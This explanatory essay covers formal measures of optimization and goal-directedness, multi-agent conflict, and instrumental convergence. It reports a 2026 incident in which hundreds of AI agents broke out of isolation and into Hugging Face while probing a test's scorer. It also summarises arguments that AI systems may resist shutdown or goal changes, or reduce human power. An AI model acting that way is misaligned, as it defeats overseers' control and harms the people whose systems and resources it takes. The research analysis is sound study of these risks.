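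We could instead claim that she wanted to make exactly those 100 turns, but describing that goal takes 100 bits, as many as listing the turns. It also doesn't help us predict her next turn, whereas knowing that she is going to the station does. Similarly, we can always invent a goal that fits the walk of the man who tossed coins at the bushes, but its description will be as long as a description of the walk.

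*Measuring Optimization Power* argues that we use some of our evidence to work out whether there is an optimizer, what it wants and how powerful it is. The goal then has to explain or predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for what we used. Yudkowsky thinks it often does, because most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for much longer than we need to observe them. Similar things also tend to want similar things, so a passenger who has taken a hundred taxis already has some evidence about what the next driver wants.

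A short description of behaviour in terms of a goal isn't enough if an even shorter one makes no mention of goals. Suppose a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row. "The coin always wants to land heads" predicts this perfectly, but so does "the coin always lands heads", so the wanting adds nothing. It would begin to add something if the coin still ended up heads after someone filed down an edge, glued a weight to one side or turned it over on the table. We could then predict the result without knowing how the coin would achieve it.

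The length of a message also depends on the language we write it in. English has a short phrase for "go to the station" but not for most of the things an alien might want. A reader of *Optimization* suggested that our idea of what intelligent beings should prefer is based on our own preferences, and that we have to justify it before applying it to aliens or AI. Yudkowsky's post offers a partial answer with the example of alien cables made of an excellent superconductor. If we found them, we could recognize them as a very good way of moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

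### The intentional stance

Yudkowsky presents the message-length test as a guide to when we should take the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants. We can also predict an object from its physics, or from what its designer built it to do. For example, we only need to know an alarm clock's design and setting to predict that it will ring at seven.

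*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and argues that an agent's preferences are interpretations we choose for some purpose, rather than facts about the world. People interpret one another in similar ways, so they feel as if they are simply seeing preferences that are there.

A person who competently pursues a good outcome can behave exactly like one who pursues a bad outcome with perfect incompetence. Suppose the owner takes out a loan, hires a builder and gets her house. Perhaps she wanted the house and chose well at every step, or perhaps she wanted brambles and always chose the action least likely to produce them. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and neither is much longer than the other. It doesn't matter which is right if we only want to know what will be standing on the plot, but it matters a lot if we want to choose a present she would like.

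Even so, we can't attribute goals however we like. Two people with the same evidence and the same map will agree that the station goal shortens the description of the taxi's route and that the 100-turn goal doesn't. The answer does depend on the observer's abilities. Yudkowsky grants that a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance towards humans, because it could follow the workings of a brain as we follow the parts of a machine. But people can't do that, so they will still need to know what a builder wants.

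### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this idea into a formal measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

To make predictions from a utility function, we also need to know how well the agent pursues it. For each level of success, the measure uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action *a* is

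*P<sub>β</sub>*(*a*) = *e*<sup>*βU*(*a*)</sup> / (the sum of *e*<sup>*βU*(*b*)</sup> over every available action *b*)

where *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of *a*. The number *β* represents how reliably the agent pursues the goal. If *β* is 0, every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. With *n* available actions, the score in bits is

the average of log<sub>2</sub> *P<sub>β</sub>*(*a*) over what the agent actually does, plus log<sub>2</sub> *n*

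using whichever *β* makes the score highest. If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

A mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell where it is. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0. If the mouse goes the right way nine times out of ten, the best *β* is about 2.2, which predicts that success rate. The score is 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. If we instead predicted success 99 percent of the time, the score would be only 0.32 bits, because we would have given each mistake a lower probability.

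| Mouse | Reaches the cheese | Score for wanting the cheese | Score for wanting the left end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs towards the cheese | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Runs towards the cheese nine times in ten | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks a direction at random | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always runs left | 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Unlike optimization power, this score doesn't depend on how rare the result is. A mouse that reliably reaches a crumb scores as much as one that reliably reaches a whole cheese, because a smaller *β* offsets the larger utility. If both ends are sealed with glass, the mouse can't reach the cheese, so every action has the same utility and the score is zero. If *β* can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The score then shows that the cheese explains the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse is good at getting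 what it wants.

The last row of the table shows that the triviality problem remains. We can give a full bit to a mouse that always runs left by supposing that it wants to be on the left. If we allow goals about the whole history, we can do the same for a mouse that chases cheese only on Tuesdays. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the user choose which variables a goal can be about, such as whether the mouse eats, and then look for the utility function of those variables that best fits the behaviour. The message-length test instead gives complicated goals a larger penalty. If we observe the mouse a hundred times and make up a separate goal for each run, we gain at most 100 bits but need about 100 bits to describe the goals.

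*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) measures goal-directedness without naming a goal. It compares two ways of producing a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a random reward function, which gives points for certain events, and then find a policy that scores well on it. A policy's goal-directedness is how likely the second method is to produce it, divided by how likely the first is. If both methods are equally likely beforehand, and a program trained to tell them apart gives an 80 percent probability that the policy came from the second, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Every policy is optimal for *some* reward function, but the score depends on how many reward functions the policy suits.

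The test used 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions per state. The program learned that policies from reward functions tended to stay put less often and to keep more places within reach. This makes sense, but it could mislead us about an agent whose goal is to stay at home.

Xu and Rivera also tested LLaMA-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They trained some copies on maths problems using feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others using feedback on only one. Feedback on a single token was meant to imitate a rare reward, which should favour planning ahead. A program that examined the models' internal activity could usually tell the two groups apart. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems, placing those with feedback on ten tokens in between. The results suggest that this kind of training leaves a detectable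 trace. They don't show that any of the models was pursuing a goal, because the program learned only to recognize how a model had been trained.

### Do language models have stable targets?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for something like a utility function in language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, reversing the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to choose the first. They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers, allowing for some randomness. The utilities fitted larger models' answers better, and larger models less often had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of such a cycle was below 1 percent.

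This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. The stone and the coin-tosser would not give us a short list of numbers that predicted new choices. But because the models had to choose, the test can't easily distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's gaps. A model that always picks whichever option comes first will look as if it considers the two equally good. To check, we could make one option slightly better and see whether that decides the model's choice.

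A stated preference also doesn't show that a model will act on it. Everitt and colleagues studied action more directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models goals that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. In one task, a model had to measure the heights of blocks and then build a tall tower from them. The researchers also tested the models on each part separately, and used the results to work out how well each model could do if it fully used its abilities.

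Most models did worse than that. For example, a model that could measure blocks accurately might not measure enough of them. Urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. How fully a model used its abilities was fairly consistent from task to task, which suggests that it is a real characteristic of the model. However, the testers supplied the goals, so the results show how hard the models worked towards a given goal, not whether they had goals of their own.

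Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is wrong every time. If it always gives the same answer, it might be aiming at the wrong thing. If it gives ten different answers, it probably isn't aiming at anything in particular. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, divided models' errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that varies between attempts, called variance. It defined *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

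The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others. These results count against the idea that a more capable system will automatically fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But incoherence is measured as a share of the total error, so a model that makes very few mistakes can still be highly incoherent. For example, an archer whose arrows scatter evenly within an inch of the bullseye has an incoherence of nearly 100 percent, but is still accurate enough to be dangerous.

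Newer systems can pursue a goal much more persistently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), it found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. That goal explains a lot of their behaviour in a few words, even though nobody could have listed their individual actions in advance.

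It is still difficult to tell whether such a target belongs to the model or to the task. A system that wants to understand its scorer during a test might have no such desire while translating a recipe. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model many unrelated tasks, put obstacles in its way, and check whether it kept returning to a target nobody had asked for.

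## What happens when two optimizers act on the same world?

Suppose the owner of the overgrown plot wants a house on it, while her neighbour wants it to stay undeveloped because a building would spoil his view. Either would probably succeed if the other moved away. To predict what will be on the plot in five years, we need to know how far their preferences conflict, what each of them can do, and who gets to act last, as well as what each of them wants.

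### Shared, opposed and mixed preferences

Two agents have *shared* preferences if they rank the outcomes in the same order. Their preferences are *fully opposed* if whatever is better for one is worse for the other. Otherwise they have *mixed motives*, agreeing about some pairs of outcomes and disagreeing about others. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) classify the situations agents face in much the same way in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and point out that cooperation is impossible only under full opposition.

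The owner ranks the house first, the cabin second and the bare plot last. If her neighbour ranks no two equally, he can order the three in six ways. One is the same as hers, one is the exact reverse, and the other four partly agree with hers. For example, if he likes the cabin best and the bare plot least, they disagree about the size of the building but agree that the brambles should go. With sixteen outcomes there are about 21 trillion possible rankings, and only one reverses hers.

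Dafoe and colleagues make a similar point about the smallest games, in which two players each choose between two options. If both players rank the four possible results without ties, there are 144 distinct games. The players are fully opposed in only six of them, because only one of the 24 ways to rank four results reverses a given ranking. Three agents can't all be fully opposed to one another. If the neighbour's and the council's rankings are both the reverse of the owner's, the two agree with each other and can work together against her.

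These counts don't measure how often agents are opposed in practice, because real agents' preferences aren't random. Two builders bidding for the same contract will always disagree about who should get it, but both would prefer that the customer not cancel the job.

Agents with reversed rankings may also agree about something once chance is involved. The owner's utilities are 0 for the bare plot, 0.75 for the cabin and 1 for the house. Suppose the neighbour's are 1, 0.75 and 0, because a hedge would hide a cabin. If they tossed a coin to decide between the house and the bare plot, each would have an expected utility of 0.5, so both would rather have the cabin for certain. Two agents have nothing to agree about only if we can rescale their utilities so that they always add up to the same total. Game theorists call this a *zero-sum* or *constant-sum* game. Here the total is 1 for the bare plot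 and the house, but 1.5 for the cabin.

### Why opponents can't both do well

Take *N* equally likely outcomes, and two agents, A and B, who rank them without ties and in opposite orders. The outcome that A ranks *k*-th has *N* − *k* outcomes below it. B prefers all of those, so B ranks the same outcome (*N* − *k* + 1)-th. Their scores for optimization power are therefore

A's score = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *k*)

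B's score = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / (*N* − *k* + 1))

An agent scores one bit or more only if the outcome is in the better half of its ranking. For A this means that *k* is at most *N*/2, and for B that *N* − *k* + 1 is at most *N*/2. If both were true, adding them would give *N* + 1 ≤ *N*, which is impossible, so at most one of the two agents can score a bit or more.

With eight outcomes, for example, A's second best is B's seventh best, and it scores 2 bits for A and 0.19 for B. A's fourth best is B's fifth best, and it scores 1 bit for A and 0.68 for B. If the owner and her neighbour treat the bare plot, the cabin and the house as equally likely, the cabin scores 0.58 bits for each of them.

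The same limit holds when outcomes tie or have different probabilities. Whatever happens, every possible outcome is at least as good as the actual one for A or for B, and the actual one is counted in both of the probabilities used in their scores. These therefore add up to more than 1, so they can't both be a half or less.

However, the limit applies to single results, not to averages. If A and B toss a coin to decide who gets their favourite among 1,024 outcomes, the winner scores 10 bits and the loser zero, so each averages 5 bits. The coin toss looks like a success for both sides because no result scores below zero.

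midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, studied a similar scarcity in an agent's *power*, which is roughly its ability to achieve many different goals. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, says that they proved power is scarce in constant-sum games, and treats games in which everyone gets the same payoff as the opposite extreme. One reader found the result rather obvious, since the better one side plays, the less room the other has to get what it wants. That seems fair, although the proof helps to show which assumptions the conclusion needs.

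### Four switches

Most conflicts are only partial. Suppose there are four switches, each on or off, and all sixteen settings are equally likely if nobody touches anything. A wants switches 1 and 2 on, while B wants switch 2 off and switch 3 on. Each would rather get one of its wishes than neither, and doesn't mind which. Only A can reach switch 1, and only B can reach switch 3. Both can reach switch 2, but B is quicker and always moves it last. Nobody touches switch 4.

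In the end, switches 1 and 3 are on and switch 2 is off. B gets both its wishes, which happens in only 4 of the 16 settings, so B scores log<sub>2</sub>(16/4) = 2 bits. A gets one of its two wishes. Four settings would give A both and eight would give it exactly one, so 12 of the 16 are at least as good for A as this one. A scores log<sub>2</sub>(16/12), or about 0.42 bits.

Without B, A would have turned on both switches and scored 2 bits. A is just as skilled as before, so the whole drop is due to B's presence. If B had wanted switch 2 on, they would both have scored 2 bits.

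The score of 0.42 understates A's effect because it assumes that all sixteen settings would be equally likely without A, when B would still have been acting. If B had acted alone, switch 2 would have been off, switch 3 on, and switch 1 on with probability one half. Against this baseline, A's result had a one in two chance of happening anyway, so A gains 1 bit.

| Baseline | A's score | B's score |
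|---|---|---|
| All sixteen settings equally likely | 0.42 bits | 2 bits |
| The other agent acting alone | 1 bit | Infinite |

B's score is infinite in the second row because A, acting alone, would certainly have left switch 2 on. B's result therefore had zero probability, and the formula gives any such result an infinite score. If A's attempt to turn on switch 2 failed one time in a hundred, B's result would have had a 1 in 200 chance, and B would score a more sensible 7.6 bits.

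A's power therefore depends on who else is acting. A can score 2 bits when it acts alone and 0.42 bits when B is also acting, and it makes a difference of 1 bit compared with what B would have done alone. Anyone deciding whether to put A in charge of the switches should know which of these numbers they have been given.

Agents with mixed motives can also both score at least 1 bit, which is impossible under full opposition. Suppose A cares more about switch 1 than about switch 2. Then only the eight settings with switch 1 on are at least as good for A as the actual result, so A scores 1 bit and B still scores 2.

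*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) adapts work by Scott Garrabrant to describe such situations without scores. An agent can *ensure* an outcome if it has an action that brings the outcome about whatever everyone else does. It *controls* an outcome if it can both ensure it and prevent it. A controls switch 1, and B controls switch 2. A can't ensure that switch 2 is on, but might still be able to *manage* it. An agent can manage an outcome if it has an action that brings the outcome about with at least some chosen probability, given how the others are likely to behave. If B falls asleep nine days out of ten, A can manage switch 2 at the 90 percent level.

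One agent can also frustrate another without opposing it. *Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) describes two players who each control one light switch. The first player wants the second player's switch on, and the second player wants both switches on. It costs the first player 5 to leave her own switch on and 4 to turn it off. Since she doesn't care whether her own switch is on, she turns it off to save 1, and the second player fails. He could solve the problem by offering to cover her extra cost, but if he can't make that offer, he is no better off than if she had opposed him.

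### Choosing a move the opponent can't see

B won switch 2 by acting after A, but in many contests neither side can wait to see what the other does. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) gives the example of a penalty kick in football, where the goalkeeper has to start moving before the ball does. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how many goals the kicker would score in ten attempts.

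| Kicker shoots | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

If the kicker had to reveal his choice first, he would do best to choose right or left, and would score 5 times in 10. If the keeper had to reveal hers first, she would do best to stay in the middle, and he would score 8 times in 10. When they choose at the same time, no fixed choice is stable. If the kicker always shoots right, the keeper will soon always go right, so he will switch to the left and she will follow.

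The answer is for both of them to choose at random, but with the right probabilities. Suppose the kicker shoots right with probability 5/12, left with probability 5/12 and to the middle with probability 1/6. If the keeper goes right, he can expect

(5/12) × 5 + (1/6) × 8 + (5/12) × 9 = 7.17 goals in ten

The kicker can also expect 7.17 if the keeper goes left or stays in the middle. She can use the same three probabilities to hold any kicker to 7.17. The kicker could announce his probabilities before the match without losing anything, as long as nobody knows where the next shot will go.

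Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that this always works when two players have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. The French mathematician Émile Borel had already tried to prove it, and had come to doubt that it was true. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, where *A* is the table of payoffs and *X* and *Y* are the two players' probabilities, the theorem is

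max<sub>*X*</sub> min<sub>*Y*</sub> *X*<sup>T</sup>*AY* = min<sub>*Y*</sub> max<sub>*X*</sub> *X*<sup>T</sup>*AY* = *v*

The left-hand side is the most the first player can guarantee, whatever the second does. The middle is the lowest amount the second player can limit the first to. The two are equal, and this shared amount, *v*, is called the *value* of the game. For the penalty kick, *v* is 7.17.

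Yudkowsky expected an intelligent agent to lose less badly than a stupid one against a powerful enemy, and the theorem gives this a precise meaning for zero-sum games. The keeper can't stop most penalties, but she can hold the kicker to an average of 7.17 goals in ten by mixing her choices. If she always goes right, a kicker who notices will score 9 in ten.

Many of the best-known successes of AI have been in zero-sum games, including chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues think this is partly because such games are easier to solve. They estimated in 2020 that when machine-learning papers cite research on multiple agents, 10 to 15 percent of those citations are to studies of purely conflicting interests, compared with about 2 percent in economics papers. Skill at these games may not carry over to the more common situations in which players can also gain by cooperating.

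### Having enough responses

The kicker could have scored eight times in ten if he could have seen the keeper's move first. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, worked out how much an agent can do with this advantage. In his game, a player called D moves first, and a player called R sees the move and responds. D can be an opponent or the weather.

Suppose a gardener wants to keep her greenhouse at 20 degrees. Without heating, it would be 20, 15, 10 or 5 degrees on any given night, depending on the cold outside. Her heater has one setting, which adds 5 degrees.

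| Temperature without heating | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 20° | 25° |
| 15° | 15° | 20° |
| 10° | 10° | 15° |
| 5° | 5° | 10° |

She can get 20 degrees on both warmer nights by leaving the heater off on one and turning it on for the other. She can get 10 degrees on both colder nights. However she uses the heater, the four kinds of night will have at least two different temperatures between them.

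The reason is that no temperature appears twice in the same column. With two columns, she can produce any one temperature on at most two kinds of night, so four kinds of night require at least two temperatures. In general, if R always makes the same response, suppose that different moves by D always lead to different outcomes. The number of different outcomes can then never be smaller than the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's responses. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, calls this the *law of requisite variety*. In logarithms it becomes

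*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>

where *V*<sub>O</sub>, *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> are the variety of the outcomes, of D's moves and of R's responses. In bits, the greenhouse has 2 for the weather and 1 for the heater, which leaves at least 1. Ashby's own summary is that "only variety can destroy variety". The law follows from how one can arrange a table, so no clever new device can get round it. To have 20 degrees every night, the gardener needs a heater with more settings.

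The law limits how many different outcomes there will be, but not how good they are. A gardener who wants to keep the temperature as close to 20 degrees as possible will turn the heater on for all three colder nights and get 20, 20, 15 and 10 degrees. She is right to prefer this, even though it gives three different temperatures instead of two.

The outcome also depends on whether D has a goal. If all four kinds of night are equally likely, the gardener can reach 20 degrees half the time. If a rival who wants her tomatoes to fail controls the vents, he will choose the coldest setting every night, and she'll never get above 10 degrees. The law gives the same limit in both cases because it counts D's possible actions. Minimax better predicts what a hostile opponent will do.

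Some defences are passive. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blocks most blows without the tortoise doing anything, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, accounts for passive protection by subtracting another term, *K*, from the right-hand side of the formula. If the gardener adds insulation so that the greenhouse never falls below 15 degrees, *K* is 1 bit. The old heater can then keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees every night.

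R also has to know what D has done. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general gets his reports through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, and however brilliant the general is, he can't respond to more variety than that in the enemy's movements.

Ashby concluded from his law of requisite variety that Hitler's power of regulation was that of one man, although people often said he had total control of Germany. Ashby admitted that the future would have to test this claim. His own account of control suggests that the claim may be less reassuring than it sounds, because someone whom a perfect regulator obeys has complete control of the outcome and only has to name the target. A dictator with thousands of obedient officials can use all their responses, so his control depends mostly on whether they obey.

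### Would each prefer the other to have no power?

A loses a switch because of B, so A might wish that B weren't there. Marks uses a toy model to argue that we should expect this of optimizers with opposed preferences. In the model, the world is in one of three states. The first optimizer likes state 1 best and state 3 least, the second has the opposite preferences, and each pushes the world towards its favourite state. The first optimizer's share of the total power is *ξ*, a number between 0 and 1, and the second optimizer has the rest.

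The update rule that Marks prints doesn't move the world towards either favourite, but it is easy to repair. Suppose that each optimizer with full power would move the world one step in its preferred direction. Starting from state 2, the new position is

2 − *ξ* + (1 − *ξ*) = 3 − 2*ξ*

A fractional position means the world could land on either of the neighbouring states. If the two optimizers are equally powerful, *ξ* is 0.5 and the world stays in state 2. If *ξ* is 0.75, the position is 1.5, so the world has an even chance of ending in state 1 or state 2. The first optimizer is certain to get state 1 only when *ξ* is 1. Each optimizer does best when the other has no influence, and Marks suggests that an advanced AI in conflict with humanity might try to reduce our power for the same reason.

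Much of this conclusion comes from the model's assumptions. The optimizers have opposite preferences and a fixed amount of power to divide between them, so each wants the other's share. Marks raises two objections himself. Neither humans nor the most capable AI systems seem to maximize expected utility, and people would presumably try not to build a machine with preferences opposed to their own. He replies in part that an AI might reduce human power as a means to some unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. That argument is about rivalry over resources, which the toy model doesn't include.

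When two agents share some goals and conflict on others, one can be better off if the other keeps its power. Suppose A also wants switch 3 on, but still can't reach it. If B leaves, A gets switch 2, but switch 3 is on only half the time. If B stays, A loses switch 2, but switch 3 is always on. Assuming that A's utility is the sum of separate values for the switches, A should want B to stay if it values switch 3 more than twice as much as switch 2. Similarly, the owner of the plot may want the only good bricklayer in town to stay, even if they disagree about the windows.

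### Disagreement in a large group

Real towns contain many people with many different aims. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment in a group as the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals. They adapted the idea from a model of public controversy, and the members can be people, AI systems or both. If everyone holds one goal and all the goals exclude one another, the score is

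the sum of 2 × *n*<sub>*g*</sub> × *n*<sub>*h*</sub> over every pair of different goals *g* and *h*, divided by *n*(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the size of the group and *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of members with goal *g*.

Suppose 1,000 people have a view about the plot. If 900 want a house and 100 want a meadow, the score is 2 × 900 × 100 / (1,000 × 999), or 0.18. If 500 want each, the score rises to 0.50, and if they split evenly among a house, a meadow, a car park and a pond, it is 0.75. For a given number of goals, the score is highest when the same number of people hold each one.

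Kierans and colleagues give (*G* − 1)/*G* as the upper limit of the score for *G* goals, which would be 0.5 for two, but small groups can exceed it. The owner and her neighbour, a group of two with incompatible goals, score 1. An evenly divided group approaches (*G* − 1)/*G* as it grows.

The full version of the measure allows goals to conflict partly, and counts disagreements less when people care less about them. Each agent has a weight from 0 to 1 for how much they care, and the measure multiplies the conflict between two agents by the square root of the product of their weights. If the owner's weight for the plot is 1 and her neighbour's is 0.25, their conflict counts half as much as it would if both weights were 1. If his weight is 0, it doesn't count at all. The measure then averages over different *problem areas*, since the same two people may quarrel about the plot and work together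 to save the village school.

In simulations with randomly assigned goals, the score varied a lot in small groups and less in larger ones. We would expect this from an average over many pairs, and we can't infer from it whether real groups become more stable as they grow.

The score doesn't measure power. If 999 people want a meadow and one wants a house, the score is only 0.002, which suggests almost perfect harmony. But if that one person owns the plot and has planning permission, they will probably build the house. Likewise, a single AI system that wanted something different from everyone else and could outmanoeuvre them all would probably get its way. The score could help a mediator see how divided a town is, but predicting the outcome also requires knowing what each side can do.

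### Sharing a goal and still failing

Two optimizers with exactly the same preferences can still get in each other's way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this *miscoordination*. They point out that the agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, which isn't always true of agents that want the same thing. Two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed preferences about who wins it, whereas two members of a relay team win or lose together.

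Suppose two drivers hear an ambulance behind them, and both want to let it through. The road is clear if they pull over to the same side, but they block it if they choose opposite sides. Neither driver has a choice that is best whatever the other does. The kicker in the penalty shoot-out, by contrast, can mix his shots so that he scores 7.17 goals in ten on average against any keeper. Hammond and colleagues note that this makes zero-sum games easier in one respect, because engineers can train a strong player for them without knowing whom it will face.

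They tested a version of the ambulance problem with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, already an old model at the time. One copy had further training on the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A separate model described images of the road to both. Copies without the further training failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulations, or 5 percent. The specialized copies failed in 31 of 40, or 77.5 percent, whereas two drivers choosing sides at random would fail only about half the time.

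The researchers taught the two copies incompatible rules, so it isn't surprising that they clashed, and the result can't show how often self-driving cars would. But each rule works well when everyone follows it, so testing either copy only with others that followed the same rule would not have revealed the problem.

When agents share a goal and have time to talk, they can usually coordinate easily. One announces its plan and the other adapts to it, since neither has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. It could persist where agents have no time to exchange messages or don't realize they need to coordinate.

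Learning from experience can be difficult too. If several agents act at once and the result is bad, they may not be able to tell whose action caused it. A driver who correctly pulled over to the right might conclude that she should have gone left, while the other driver concludes that going right would have been better, and next time they block the road again.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, considers several people who each rely on a machine to act for them. It treats similar preferences and competence as separate requirements. The machines must pursue what their owners want, and the owners' aims must be compatible. The machines must also be good at their jobs, both individually and together. For example, two cars might both pursue their owners' shared aim of letting an ambulance through, but still block the road because they drive or coordinate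 badly.

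## Must optimizers with different goals get in each other's way?

Optimizers can get in each other's way even when their goals are compatible in principle. Suppose a potter in the next village wants to fill a warehouse with pots. The potter doesn't care whether a house gets built on the owner's plot, and a full warehouse wouldn't prevent it. But bricks and pots are both made of clay, so if the local pit holds 100 tonnes and each project needs 60, at least one will fall short.

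Clay is an *instrumental goal* for both of them, meaning they want it because it helps them get something else. Some instrumental goals, such as energy, time and safety, are useful for almost anything. Two agents whose final goals have nothing in common may therefore compete for the same fuel.

### From Omohundro to a universe in regions

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would, by default, have reasons to stay in working order, keep their current goals and gather resources. For example, a system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips will protect itself if it expects that its absence would mean fewer paperclips. It will also resist a change to its goals if it expects the change to have the same effect. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into the thesis of *instrumental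 convergence*, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals because those goals help with a wide range of final goals.

Waser and Tipler disagreed. Waser thought intelligent systems would have to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly any goal. Tipler thought resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave people alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to find out which assumptions such claims depend on.

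Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. An action can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, and it chooses the plan with the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every final state there.

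Such a region can still be useful. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that pays back whatever resources it borrows and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually repays the energy that went into making it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

- If an indifferent agent can fit a cheap lunch around a best plan for the other regions, at least one best plan includes taking resources from the region.
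- If those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, *every* best plan includes taking some.
- If the agent cares about the region a little, this is still true as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

The proofs are easy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already agreed with Omohundro. The proofs rely on the fact that extra resources never hurt the agent in this model. They show only that the agent takes some of the region's resources, not that it takes all of them.

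In a toy example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1 in any region, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can then use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Suppose the agent's own region is 0000, and it is indifferent to the region where people live, which is 1011. The agent's best plan is to burn all four of the people's bits and use the energy to turn its own region into 1111.

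An agent that cares about the people's region isn't necessarily better for them. If it values 1s there more than in its own region, it will burn one of its own bits to change 1011 into 1111, which is no improvement if the people wanted 1011. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think we should expect this kind of mismatch, because human preferences are so complicated and so independent of the agent's.

The model has only one real agent, though. Everyone else is part of the environment, and the agent can somehow predict their reactions. We can learn from the model why an optimizer would want what others have, but little about what happens when the others want it back.

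### Power without a known goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what we can predict about an agent if we don't know its goal. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on which state it is in. A reward one step later counts only *γ* times as much, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

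POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] over possible reward functions *R*

Here *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an agent starting from *s* would collect if it pursued *R* perfectly. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

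In their main example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good or enter a left or right room, from which it can't return. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the right room the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay only at the lower spot and has to step back down after each visit to the upper one. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and *γ* is close to 1.

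| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower spot | Stay, or alternate between the two spots | 0.58 |
| Right room, lower spot | Stay, or move to the upper spot and stay there | 0.67 |

One random reward averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3. In the right-hand room, the agent can collect the better reward at every step. In the left-hand room, it can collect the better reward only every other step if that reward is in the upper spot, so its overall average there is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

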